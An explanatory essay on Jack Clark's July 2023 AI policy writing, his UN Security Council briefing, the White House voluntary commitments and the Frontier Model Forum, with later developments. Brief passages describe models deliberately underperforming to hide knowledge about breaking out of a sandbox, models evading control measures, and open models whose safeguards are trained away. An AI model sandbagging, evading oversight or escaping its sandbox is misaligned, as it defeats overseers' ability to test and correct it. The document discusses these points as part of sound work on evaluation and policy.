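# Import AI in July 2023: the UN Security Council briefing and the voluntary commitments

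## The newsletter in July 2023 and the essay on the UK's AI taskforce

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since 2016. In July 2023, Clark briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI. That month Anthropic and six other companies also made non-binding pledges to the White House, and Anthropic and three competitors founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Clark's most detailed policy writing that month, however, was about what a new British government team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, should do with about £100 million.

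### Import AI and its author

The first issue of *Import AI* went out on 1 August 2016 and contained a handful of short notes with links, including one on bias in language data and one on a pronoun puzzle that computers kept getting wrong. By 2023 the notes had grown into small reviews. In a typical issue from June of that year, Clark's *Import AI 332*, most items summarise one paper or announcement, give some of the results and end with a paragraph of opinion headed "Why this matters". The issue closes with a very short science-fiction story written as patch notes for legally conscious software, which list a tendency to insist that God is real among the known faults.

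Clark says the newsletter is meant to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people, because he believes closing information gaps helps keep societies stable. The biography on his site puts the readership at 70,000 a week. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a newer biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, puts it above 100,000. Neither figure dates from July 2023.

Clark came to AI as a reporter, covering distributed computer systems for The Register, a technology news site, and then neural networks for Bloomberg. Three weeks after the newsletter began, he told readers that he was joining OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, to explain AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and that he would keep writing in his spare time. He became OpenAI's policy director and then co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has worked for a company of the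 kind the newsletter covers for nearly all of its run. Older biographies list him as Anthropic's head of policy. Anthropic now gives his title as Head of Public Benefit, and he leads the Anthropic Institute, a unit that studies how powerful AI affects jobs, security and the law.

### Models, weights, APIs and evaluations

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With further training, it can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it by training it further.

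Most leading companies keep their models' weights private and offer an API, which lets a customer's software send queries to a model on the company's machines and receive its answers. The company can then watch for abuse, refuse requests or cut off customers. In July 2023, Meta instead released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights people can download. Clark wrote in *Import AI 335* (2023) that such a release gives up all the controls that an API allows.

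An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how people could misuse it or how it tends to behave. It can range from a set of exam questions to a simulated computer network for the model to break into. Governments worry most about frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

### July 2023, day by day

| Date | What Clark published | Outside events |
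|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Essay on the UK taskforce, on his personal site | |
| 10 July | Import AI 334, which promotes the essay | |
| 18 July | Remarks to the UN Security Council | The Council's first meeting on AI |
| 21 July | | Seven companies, including Anthropic, make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 26 July | | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum |
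| 31 July | Import AI 335 | |

Import AI is a weekly newsletter, but only two issues came out in July 2023, probably because Clark had a newborn and was on paternity leave when he wrote the essay. Issue 335 came out after all three outside events and mentions none of them, so his policy views that month have to come from the essay and the UN remarks.

### The taskforce and Clark's proposal for it

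The British government had announced the taskforce in March 2023 and its first £100 million in April, with a remit much wider than safety testing. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* defines "foundation models" as AI systems that learn from massive data sets and can serve many different tasks. The aim was for Britain to build and adopt them. The money was to go into infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots in public services expected within six months. The remit also included safety and reliability, partly because ministers thought people would not adopt systems they did not trust.

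By July the taskforce had a head, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Clark's essay *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* proposed that it do a single job, evaluating frontier models, and left out procurement and pilots. He thought Britain was unusually well placed to do this because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters there, the main parties and the prime minister took AI seriously, and the country could act as a bridge between the United States and the European Union. Clark told readers of *Import AI 334*, where he pointed them to the essay, that he normally wrote either very general public pieces or very specific private memos, and that he wanted to try publishing something more opinionated and specific than most policy writing.

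The essay ranks the taskforce's possible work from P0 to P3. P0 is work that must be done for anything else to be useful. P1 is high priority. P2 deserves some resources, though the taskforce might have less to contribute there, and P3 is nice to have.

**P0: access.** Clark thought the taskforce should be able to put any question to any important model and study the answers. Officials could then check claims by OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind about their own models. They could run a freely circulating model, such as Meta's first LLaMA, on government machines to see whether it lent itself to serious misuse. They could also examine new models before release. Clark imagined the government telling a company it could go ahead only if government experts could first test for a particular danger. He estimated that an API would be enough for about 90 per cent of this work, and thought the taskforce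 should handle weights only where no API exists, as with a leaked model.

**P1: tests for misuse and misalignment.** On misuse, Clark wanted the taskforce to favour dangers that a government can judge better than a company can, for instance because it can compare a model's answers with classified information. Alignment is the question of whether a model behaves as people intend, and he was less sure what a test for it should look like. His example, which he said might turn out to be wrong, was deception. Testers would question a model about its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it runs in, and about what it would take to break out. If the model deliberately gave worse answers than it could, that would point to a crude awareness of its own situation. (He did not explain how testers would tell a model that hides its knowledge from one that has none, which is much of the difficulty.)

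Clark also warned that evaluating AI systems is miserable work, and compared it to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a character keeps stepping on rakes. The software is bad, the tests are easy to misuse and new ones are expensive. Yet in hundreds of conversations, he had found that policymakers assumed good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed. Even a taskforce that only tried hard and reported how difficult the work was would teach them something. He had also discussed the lack of tests in issue 332, when he welcomed the launch of Apollo Research, an organisation that builds tests for deceptive behaviour. Lawmakers can hardly require safety tests that nobody has written, which he called the chicken-and-egg problem of AI policy.

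**P2: societal impact, method, reports and rules.** Four projects share this rank.

- Clark wanted a combined set of tests for social effects such as bias, drawing on the many that researchers had already published. He ranked it below misuse because universities, think tanks and companies were doing this work and he saw no special advantage for a British taskforce.
- He wanted a better science of evaluation, one that could explain why some tests are reliable and others mislead. Its success would hang almost entirely on the access and testing above it, and outside scientists might do it better once the taskforce had published its results.
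- He suggested a short report on the state of the field every six months. Plenty of groups wrote such reports already, including the AI Index at Stanford, which Clark then co-chaired. He thought policy bodies spend too much time "producing paper" that looks like analysis and changes little.
- He thought the taskforce could propose regulation once it could measure the things regulation is meant to control. The danger here was political. Proposing rules makes enemies inside government, and the taskforce would probably need the prime minister's backing.

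**P3: grants.** Clark wrote that giving out money is an easy way to feel influential and can be a spectacular waste. He would wait to make grants until the testing had shown where the gaps were.

Most of these placements depend on whether a task can start before the taskforce has access and working tests, and whether somebody outside government is already doing it. The second consideration counts most against societal-impact testing. Clark partly argued against its low rank, on the grounds that a team already studying a model's harms would miss a chance if it never asked how those harms spread through society.

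### Fifteen to twenty people

Clark's staffing list is short enough to give in full:

- three engineers to build the software for running and querying models
- two engineers to set up and maintain the computing cluster
- one engineer to look after the collection of tests
- five to ten researchers, engineers and subject experts to write new tests
- two technical project managers
- one communications professional
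- one full-time leader, who would also keep up relations with AI companies and universities

That makes 15 to 20 people, at least 11 of them technical. Nobody on the list trains models, which Clark considered far more expensive and unnecessary for the job. He wanted the cluster on a commercial cloud service because he expected government computing to be slow and poor. He emphasized engineers because he thought government taskforces usually fail for lack of technical staff, either coming to believe whatever the industry tells them or writing papers too general to use. He acknowledged that he might be putting too much emphasis on technical staff.

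### State capacity and the "public option"

At the end of the essay, Clark explained that he wrote it because he thought governments had very little time to build state capacity, meaning their own staff, skill and equipment for understanding and overseeing AI. If they didn't build it in time, he expected large-scale regulatory capture, with companies shaping the rules meant to control them while they built ever stronger systems. He called this "a quiet and dull transfer of power".

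Clark's alternative was a "public option" for superintelligence, meaning a way of deploying AI that gives the public, academics and governments more say than they had in 2023, when a few companies made most of the decisions among themselves. In American politics the phrase usually means a government-run health insurance plan that competes with private ones, but Clark ruled out state-run AI. His first step was to help governments understand frontier models and test them credibly. He gave no later steps.

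Clark wrote in a personal capacity and warned twice that the essay might not match Anthropic's institutional view. He still had an interest in the matter, since he had co-founded one of the companies whose claims the taskforce would be checking. His proposals partly suited those companies. Testing through an API would be a small burden for them, and he placed new regulation well down his list. But his top priorities included letting the government hold up a release until its own experts had tested the model, which would be a real constraint.

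### What Britain built

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair. As of June 2026 the institute listed £66 million in funding a year and more than 100 technical staff, several times the size of the team Clark described. In October 2026 HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced a further £120 million for it in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

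Much of the institute's work falls under the two items Clark ranked highest. It tests leading models before and after release, and it studies cyber misuse, alignment, and whether models can evade attempts to control them. It also publishes its testing software, Inspect, which several other countries' institutes use, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But it also has more than £15 million for research grants, which Clark ranked last, and it counts priority access to the government's supercomputing programme among its assets, where he had recommended a commercial cloud.

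The overlap is not evidence that the essay influenced anyone in government. Others besides Clark were also pressing for evaluation in the summer of 2023. The *2023 July "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2023), from a mailing list for researchers in the field, noted his essay alongside the launch of Apollo Research and said that AI companies seemed willing to give the taskforce early access.

That access has been substantial. In 2026, when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States allowed to assess it, according to the think tank CEPA. Within a week, the institute published a warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure previously thought secure.

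Another 2026 evaluation bears on Clark's worry about freely circulating models. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models with those of closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The result covers only cyber skills, but it suggests that about half a year after a closed model reaches a worrying level of hacking ability, anyone may be able to download a comparable model, whose safeguards they can train away.

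### Access on the companies' terms

The institute could test those open models without asking anybody, and it can get access to closed models already on sale without much difficulty. To test models before release, however, it depends on the companies it is examining. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. To show how fragile the arrangement is, they recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

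Clark had not settled this point in 2023. He described pre-release testing in which a government could allow a release "only if" conditions were met, but his staffing list relied on the leader's good relations with the laboratories for access to models. Britain has built those relations but has passed no law that lets the government impose such conditions. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), counted the lack of statutory powers among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had already called in July for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, as MLex reported in *UK AI model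 testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

The government has replied that the voluntary system works. In August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The next month, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

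A better argument for the voluntary system is that companies benefit from it. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute's specialists find weaknesses in the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, which the companies can then repair. That gives developers their own reason to keep sharing models, and the September interruption began with a request from Washington. A British access law might not have prevented that interruption. Most of the strongest developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee concedes, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could keep an untested model off the British market, but a company under pressure from its own government might accept that loss.

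## Jack Clark's briefing to the UN Security Council, 18 July

Thirteen days after publishing his essay on the British taskforce, Clark made much the same argument to the UN Security Council. He said that AI was giving political power to a small number of companies, including his own, and that governments could not hold those companies accountable until they could test the companies' systems.

### The 9381st meeting

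Britain held the Council's rotating presidency in July 2023 and used it to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI, chaired by the foreign secretary, James Cleverly. China had co-hosted an informal meeting on emerging technologies in 2021. The British government was also preparing a summit on AI safety for the autumn. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Security Council Report's preview of the July meeting, treats the meeting as part of a wider British campaign and predicts that members will disagree about whether the Council should discuss AI at all.

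The British ambassador had circulated a concept note to guide the discussion. In *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Woodward (2023) first described how AI could help the UN, such as by watching for ceasefire breaches in real time, making mine clearance more accurate and forecasting where people would be forced to flee. She then described the dangers, from disinformation and cyberattacks to the design of weapons of mass destruction. She asked members to consider how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk of AI making conflicts worse. Britain proposed no resolution, and the meeting ended without one after a little over two hours.

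Three people briefed the Council before its members spoke: António Guterres, the UN secretary-general; Clark; and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark and Zeng appeared by video.

### Clark's argument

Clark opened with his conclusion, telling governments that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors" (verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting*, 2023). He said they should build state capacity and make powerful AI a shared project across society.

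Clark noted that a decade earlier, DeepMind had published research on teaching an AI system to play *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. By 2023, the same techniques were producing systems that could beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. Companies had the computers, data and capital for this kind of work, so he expected them to go on defining the technology.

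Clark saw two sources of danger in the systems themselves. The first was misuse, because harmful abilities often accompany useful ones. A system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. The second was unpredictability. Developers do not understand why their systems work, and he compared them to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Users therefore find abilities that the developers never anticipated, and a system may show subtle faults only after its release. The situation was more fragile because so few organisations were building the technology.

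Clark then asked his listeners to think of AI as human labour instead of as a technology. Customers can buy and sell this labour at the speed of a computer, and it keeps getting cheaper and more capable. The sellers were all companies, and he said that anyone who sells a substitute for labour to the whole world gains political influence. He thought the policy questions were easier to see this way. If anyone with enough money and data can create an artificial expert, governments have to decide who may create or sell such experts and which kinds to allow.

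Clark used the same analogy to argue that governments should test AI systems, just as employers and the state test people before trusting them with critical jobs in the emergency services or the military. The European Union, China, the United States and Britain had all put testing into their AI plans. But there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing a frontier model for discrimination, misuse or safety, which left companies knowing far more than the governments they dealt with. Clark said that sensible regulation starts with being able to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw, and that regulation fails when it starts with "grand policy ideas" that nobody can measure. He expected regulatory capture if there was no investment in evaluation.

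Testing would address only part of the problem Clark described. Good tests would reduce the companies' advantage in information, but he had traced their power to computers, data and capital, and tests would not give governments any of these. He left the "public option" from his taskforce essay out of the speech.

### "Big tech can't be trusted"

Clark objected to an arrangement in which a few competing firms make the decisions, and he accused none of them of bad faith. The Associated Press story on the meeting, which ClickOrlando ran as *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), made him sound like a whistleblower. The full headline adds "to guarantee AI safety", but Clark didn't say that companies couldn't be trusted to do this. He used the word "trust" once, to say that reliable evaluation would let companies earn it.

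Still, the headline is a fair inference from one of his points. Without a standard test for safety, outsiders cannot check a company's claim that its model is safe, even if the company is honest.

### Safety and the concentration of power

Clark posted the speech on his site with a preface that goes further than anything he told the Council. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, he wrote that many people who work on AI policy and safety seem to consider safety a more important issue than the concentration of power. He considered the two linked. He thought that even if developers fully solved safety, centralised power over AI could make society so unstable that the achievement "may not mean much". He acknowledged that this was "a somewhat controversial position to some people" and said he would write more about it.

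People who put safety first do so mainly because a loss of control could be permanent. Societies sometimes break up monopolies and remove bad governments, but if an AI system escapes everyone's control, it hardly matters which company built it, and there may be no second attempt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, wrote in a 2026 comment that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. In the comment, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he argued that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

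The two views are logically compatible. Someone can accept Clark's claim that safety is not enough and still work on safety first, on the grounds that nothing else survives if safety fails. The aims conflict when pursuing one undermines the other. For example, a government might make AI easier to control by letting only three or four laboratories develop it, but that would give those laboratories the kind of power Clark was worried about.

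### What Guterres and Yi Zeng proposed

Guterres, who spoke first, thought AI would be hard to govern for reasons that overlap with Clark's. The public already had access to powerful models. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world almost without a trace. And private companies led the field to an extent with few parallels in other strategic technologies. His main proposals were more concrete than Clark's:

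- a new UN entity to help govern AI, inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research
- an advisory board, which he was already setting up, to report on options for global governance by the end of 2023
- a binding ban on lethal weapons that work without human control, with negotiations to finish by 2026
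- a general principle that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons

Yi Zeng had a lower opinion of current AI than Clark did, and feared its future at least as much. He said generative AI processes information without understanding it, so it should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries. He also objected to chatbots writing "I think", because there is no "I" in the model. In the long run he saw a risk of human extinction, because people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades. He suggested the Council set up an expert working group on AI for peace and security, and wanted the UN to play the central role in a global framework.

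### How Council members responded

The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, mostly described what his government was already doing. President Biden had met the leading AI companies in May, a federal agency had published voluntary guidelines on managing risk, and the United States was inviting other countries to endorse a declaration on responsible military use. DeLaurentis said that no state should use AI to censor or repress people. He welcomed further discussion in the Council but did not mention Guterres's new entity.

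China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a coordinating role for the UN and each country's freedom to govern AI according to its own conditions. He wanted humanity to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", and said leading companies should make clear who is responsible for what. He also attacked "certain developed countries" for forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological development.

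Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the meeting should be happening. He said the British note gave no concrete argument for a link between AI and international peace and security, and that specialised UN groups were already discussing weapons and cybersecurity. He read out a chatbot's answer to whether AI threatens peace. Although the answer listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation, Polyanskiy concluded that it supported his position. He wanted states to take the lead in regulating AI but opposed any supranational oversight body.

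Brazil and Ghana shared Russia's doubts about the forum. Brazil's representative, who had ChatGPT write his opening paragraph, thought it premature to see AI mainly as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. Ghana did not want the discussion confined to the Council. Both countries wanted wider participation, while Russia was also resisting international oversight. Malta and Albania, by contrast, saw a role for the Council.

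Hardly anyone took up Clark's central proposal. Switzerland cited him in support of a common framework for governments, businesses and researchers, and Zhang called for stronger evaluation throughout an AI system's life. Neither discussed who would write the tests or pay for them.

### An interested speaker

Clark did not hide his stake, naming Claude among the models that "corporate interests" were developing. But he had the same conflict of interest as in the taskforce essay, and he spoke three days before Anthropic made its pledges to the White House. The Associated Press noted a common suspicion about such advice, that regulation favours rich early leaders because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Clark's order of work was also convenient for AI companies, which can keep releasing models if rules have to wait for good measurements that do not yet exist.

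Clark's argument is not wrong just because he may profit from it. Parts of it also went against Anthropic's interests, since he was asking governments to take away an advantage the company enjoyed. The worry about compliance costs applies less to tests that governments pay for and run themselves.

A more serious weakness is that he asked the companies for nothing specific. He spoke of accountability in general and left out even the essay's idea of holding a release until government tests are done.

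### Tests and binding limits

Ecuador's representative, Hernán Pérez Loose, told the Council that ethical principles and responsible behaviour were indispensable but not sufficient, and called for a legally binding international framework. That suggests a different objection to Clark's approach, which is that governments may build tests but never set limits. Britain's testing institute still has no legal right to see a model, which lends some support to this objection.

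Clark answered that a rule nobody can measure will fail, and he was right about many rules. A regulator that licenses models needs some way to decide which ones to refuse. Mozambique proposed an intergovernmental treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk, and somebody would have to produce that evidence.

But some limits on AI don't depend on testing models. A ban on weapons that kill without human control restricts what armies do regardless of how models score, and so does a rule that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Tests may also remain inadequate for a long time. Mowshowitz quotes Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and wrote in 2026 that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Clark was right that governments needed to start on evaluation early, but his case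 for making other policy wait for it was weaker.

### The UN's work on AI since 2023

Envoy's *Security Council Confronts AI* lists the Council's second and third formal meetings on AI as one led by the United States in 2024 and one led by South Korea in September 2025. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'* reports that speakers at the 2025 meeting still called AI a "double-edged sword", as Zhang had two years before.

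France called another high-level meeting on 23 September 2026. This time three of the four invited speakers ran AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The fourth, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The earlier divisions remained. The United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia again wanted each state to set its own controls.

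Outside the Council, the UN now has two standing arrangements for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, gives all countries the same evidence to work from. The ITU (2026) reported that the panel presented preliminary findings in July 2026, around the time of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue, a two-day meeting in Geneva that gives every country a voice, will reconvene in New York in May 2027 (ITU, 2026). Clark is also involved in the UN's work as a member of the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of politicians and technology executives that first met the same week as the Dialogue, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026).

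Of the bodies Guterres named as models in 2023, the panel most resembles the one on climate change, and nothing yet resembles the nuclear agency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 he was still asking the Council for common methods to evaluate frontier systems, independent oversight and accountability for the companies. He also repeated his call to "urgently launch" negotiations on autonomous weapons, which in 2023 he had wanted finished by 2026.

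### Clark and "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026 Clark was more worried about speed. In May he said there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The next month he and Marina Favaro published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which gives some evidence that the comparison with labour has held up. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026.

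Clark and Favaro argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that institutions and safety research could catch up. They thought a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. Several leading laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Scientific American pointed out that no treaty obliges rival companies and governments to accept the same limits. Clark and Favaro expected Anthropic to slow down if its competitors verifiably did so.

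On 28 July 2026 Clark signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 1,324 signatures by 2 August. Nearly half of the early signatures came from Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed.

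In 2023 Clark had wanted governments to be able to measure AI systems. Three years later he wanted them to be able to slow the whole field down, which would require much more than measurement. The statement does not mention the concentration of power, which he had refused to rank below safety. Some signers raised it in their comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. Luke Drago, of the AI company Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI, and said he had signed because a mechanism invented in a crisis would probably be bad.

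The signers made their request to a government that had shown little enthusiasm for slowing AI development. At the Council's September meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

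## The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, 21 and 26 July

On 21 July 2023, three days after Clark's UN briefing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises to the White House about testing, protecting and labelling their AI systems. On 26 July, four of the seven founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Clark had just warned the Security Council about regulatory capture, and both arrangements largely left the companies to judge their own conduct.

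### The eight commitments

The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). None of its eight commitments was binding. A company that broke one faced no penalty, and no agency was responsible for checking compliance. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force.

| Commitment | What a company must do | Could an outsider check? |
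|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and independent experts probe major new models for risks such as weapons design, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias | Partly. The company must publish its procedures, but outsiders can't see how hard the testers tried |
| 2. Information sharing | Join or set up a forum on safety standards, and work towards sharing risks with companies and governments | Membership, yes. What members tell each other, no |
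| 3. Weight security | Restrict access to unreleased weights, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely | Hardly, unless a theft comes to light |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who report weaknesses, or add AI to an existing bug-bounty programme | Yes. A bounty works only if people know about it |
| 5. Labelling | Give AI-generated audio and images a watermark or a record of their origin, and offer a tool that recognises the company's own output | Yes, by testing the output |
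| 6. Public reports | Publish each significant new model's abilities, limits, suitable uses, safety tests and social risks | Yes, though the company may hold back dangerous findings |
| 7. Research on social risks | "Commit generally" to safety research, privacy, protecting children and strong safety teams | Barely. The text sets no standard for success |
| 8. Society's challenges | Support frontier AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help educate students, workers and citizens | Outsiders can see projects, but the text sets no amount |

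Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so those commitments covered no model then on sale. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that those commitments did not cover. The White House closed this gap in September 2023 by changing the comparison to the most advanced model the company itself had produced.

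Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, thought most of the commitments were so vague that everyone could declare success without doing much new. In The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, he made an exception for watermarking, which he called concrete and measurable. A business that uses AI to write its marketing copy may not want readers to know, so a developer that adds watermarks alone could lose customers to one that doesn't. A joint promise reduces that risk. But the commitment covers only audio and visual content, so it would not have applied to the marketing copy in Ng's example.

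### What the pledge on weights left open

Under the commitment to protect model weights, a company must treat the weights of an unreleased model as core intellectual property. It must limit access to people whose jobs require it, store the weights securely, and run an insider-threat detection programme as strong as the one protecting its most valuable trade secrets. These measures are meant to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

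The pledge to safeguard model weights is meant to prevent leaks, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing weights on purpose. Executives could release a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks without breaking their promise, although the public would end up with the same file as if an employee had leaked it. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, but the company published Llama 2 deliberately. Within a week of that release, somebody had posted an "uncensored" version, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*.

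Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies promised to release weights "only when intended" but did not say how they would decide. The seven companies had not reached a consensus. Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders hold developers to account and help find faults, while opponents worry about misuse. Both sides also have commercial reasons for their positions.

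The pledge still had some value. American officials feared that China and other adversaries would steal leading models, and the Center for AI Safety argued that good security also eases the race between companies, since a developer that doesn't expect theft can spend longer on safety tests. But the companies already had strong reasons to guard their most valuable models, and the pledge left them to decide the harder question of when not to give them away.

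### How the Forum began

The commitment on information sharing required each company to join or establish a forum, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced theirs five days later. The founding announcement, which Anthropic (2023) published along with the others, gives four aims:

- advance safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations
- identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models
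- share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies
- support applications that address society's greatest challenges

The last of these repeats the White House commitment almost word for word, down to the early detection of cancer.

The Forum defined frontier models as large, versatile machine-learning systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy such models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint work. Taken literally, the definition excludes every organisation, because no existing model can exceed the capabilities of all existing models. The founders presumably meant companies at the leading edge. The Forum now asks for evidence that a company has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale,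 according to its *Membership* page.

The founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a governing board of six people, one from each member company, and mentions no advisory board.

Amazon, Inflection and Meta had signed the White House commitments but were not among the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, which were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI, one commenter on the founders' announcement took Meta's absence as a sign that membership would require companies to give something up. Another doubted that anyone had shut Meta out and hoped it would improve and join. Meta joined in May 2024 and continued to release open-weight models.

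### Praise and objections

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, called the commitments timely and technically well informed. It particularly welcomed testing for biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, and hoped the agreement would lead to binding law. Ee and O'Brien saw a practical benefit in the promise to share information, because competitors who cooperate on safety may worry about breaking antitrust law and a White House endorsement could reassure them.

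The most serious gap in the commitments was that the companies promised to look for dangerous abilities but not to do anything in particular if they found some. As the Center for AI Safety pointed out, no company promised to withhold a model that crossed a "red line". Ee and O'Brien asked whether senior managers would have to see the test results before approving a release, and whether outside experts would examine the final model or only an earlier version that might still change. The commitments cover neither point. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), added that nobody had said who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable.

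The promise to develop and deploy frontier AI for society's greatest challenges has a different problem. Anyone who thinks frontier systems are dangerous has reason to object when a safety agreement commits companies to building more of them. The companies were going to do so anyway, so the promise also changes little. The White House justified it by saying that the point of managing AI's risks is to get its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum has the same aim. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who welcomed Meta's absence didn't think the Frontier Model Forum's programme as a whole would substantially accelerate AI development, though parts of it might make models more useful for specific tasks.

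The Forum was also accused of being a lobby. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, asked Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, about this. Fagan assumed that "everyone who walks into a policymaker's office is not an altruist". He said companies would always know more about their systems than regulators did, so lawmakers would have to use the Forum's expertise, but cautiously. He held policymakers responsible for preventing undue influence. They would need some expertise of their own to do that, and Clark had spent the month arguing that they lacked it.

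Google, Microsoft and OpenAI referred Confino to their announcement, and Anthropic did not respond. In the announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said that AI needed oversight and governance and that the companies building the most powerful models had to agree on safety practices. A comment quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum offers a better defence, which is that if several competing developers show that an evaluation is workable, governments can quickly require it of everyone. This could also produce weak rules, because the tests that all the companies find workable may be the ones they all expect to pass.

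### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In September 2023, the White House (2023) announced a second group of eight signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

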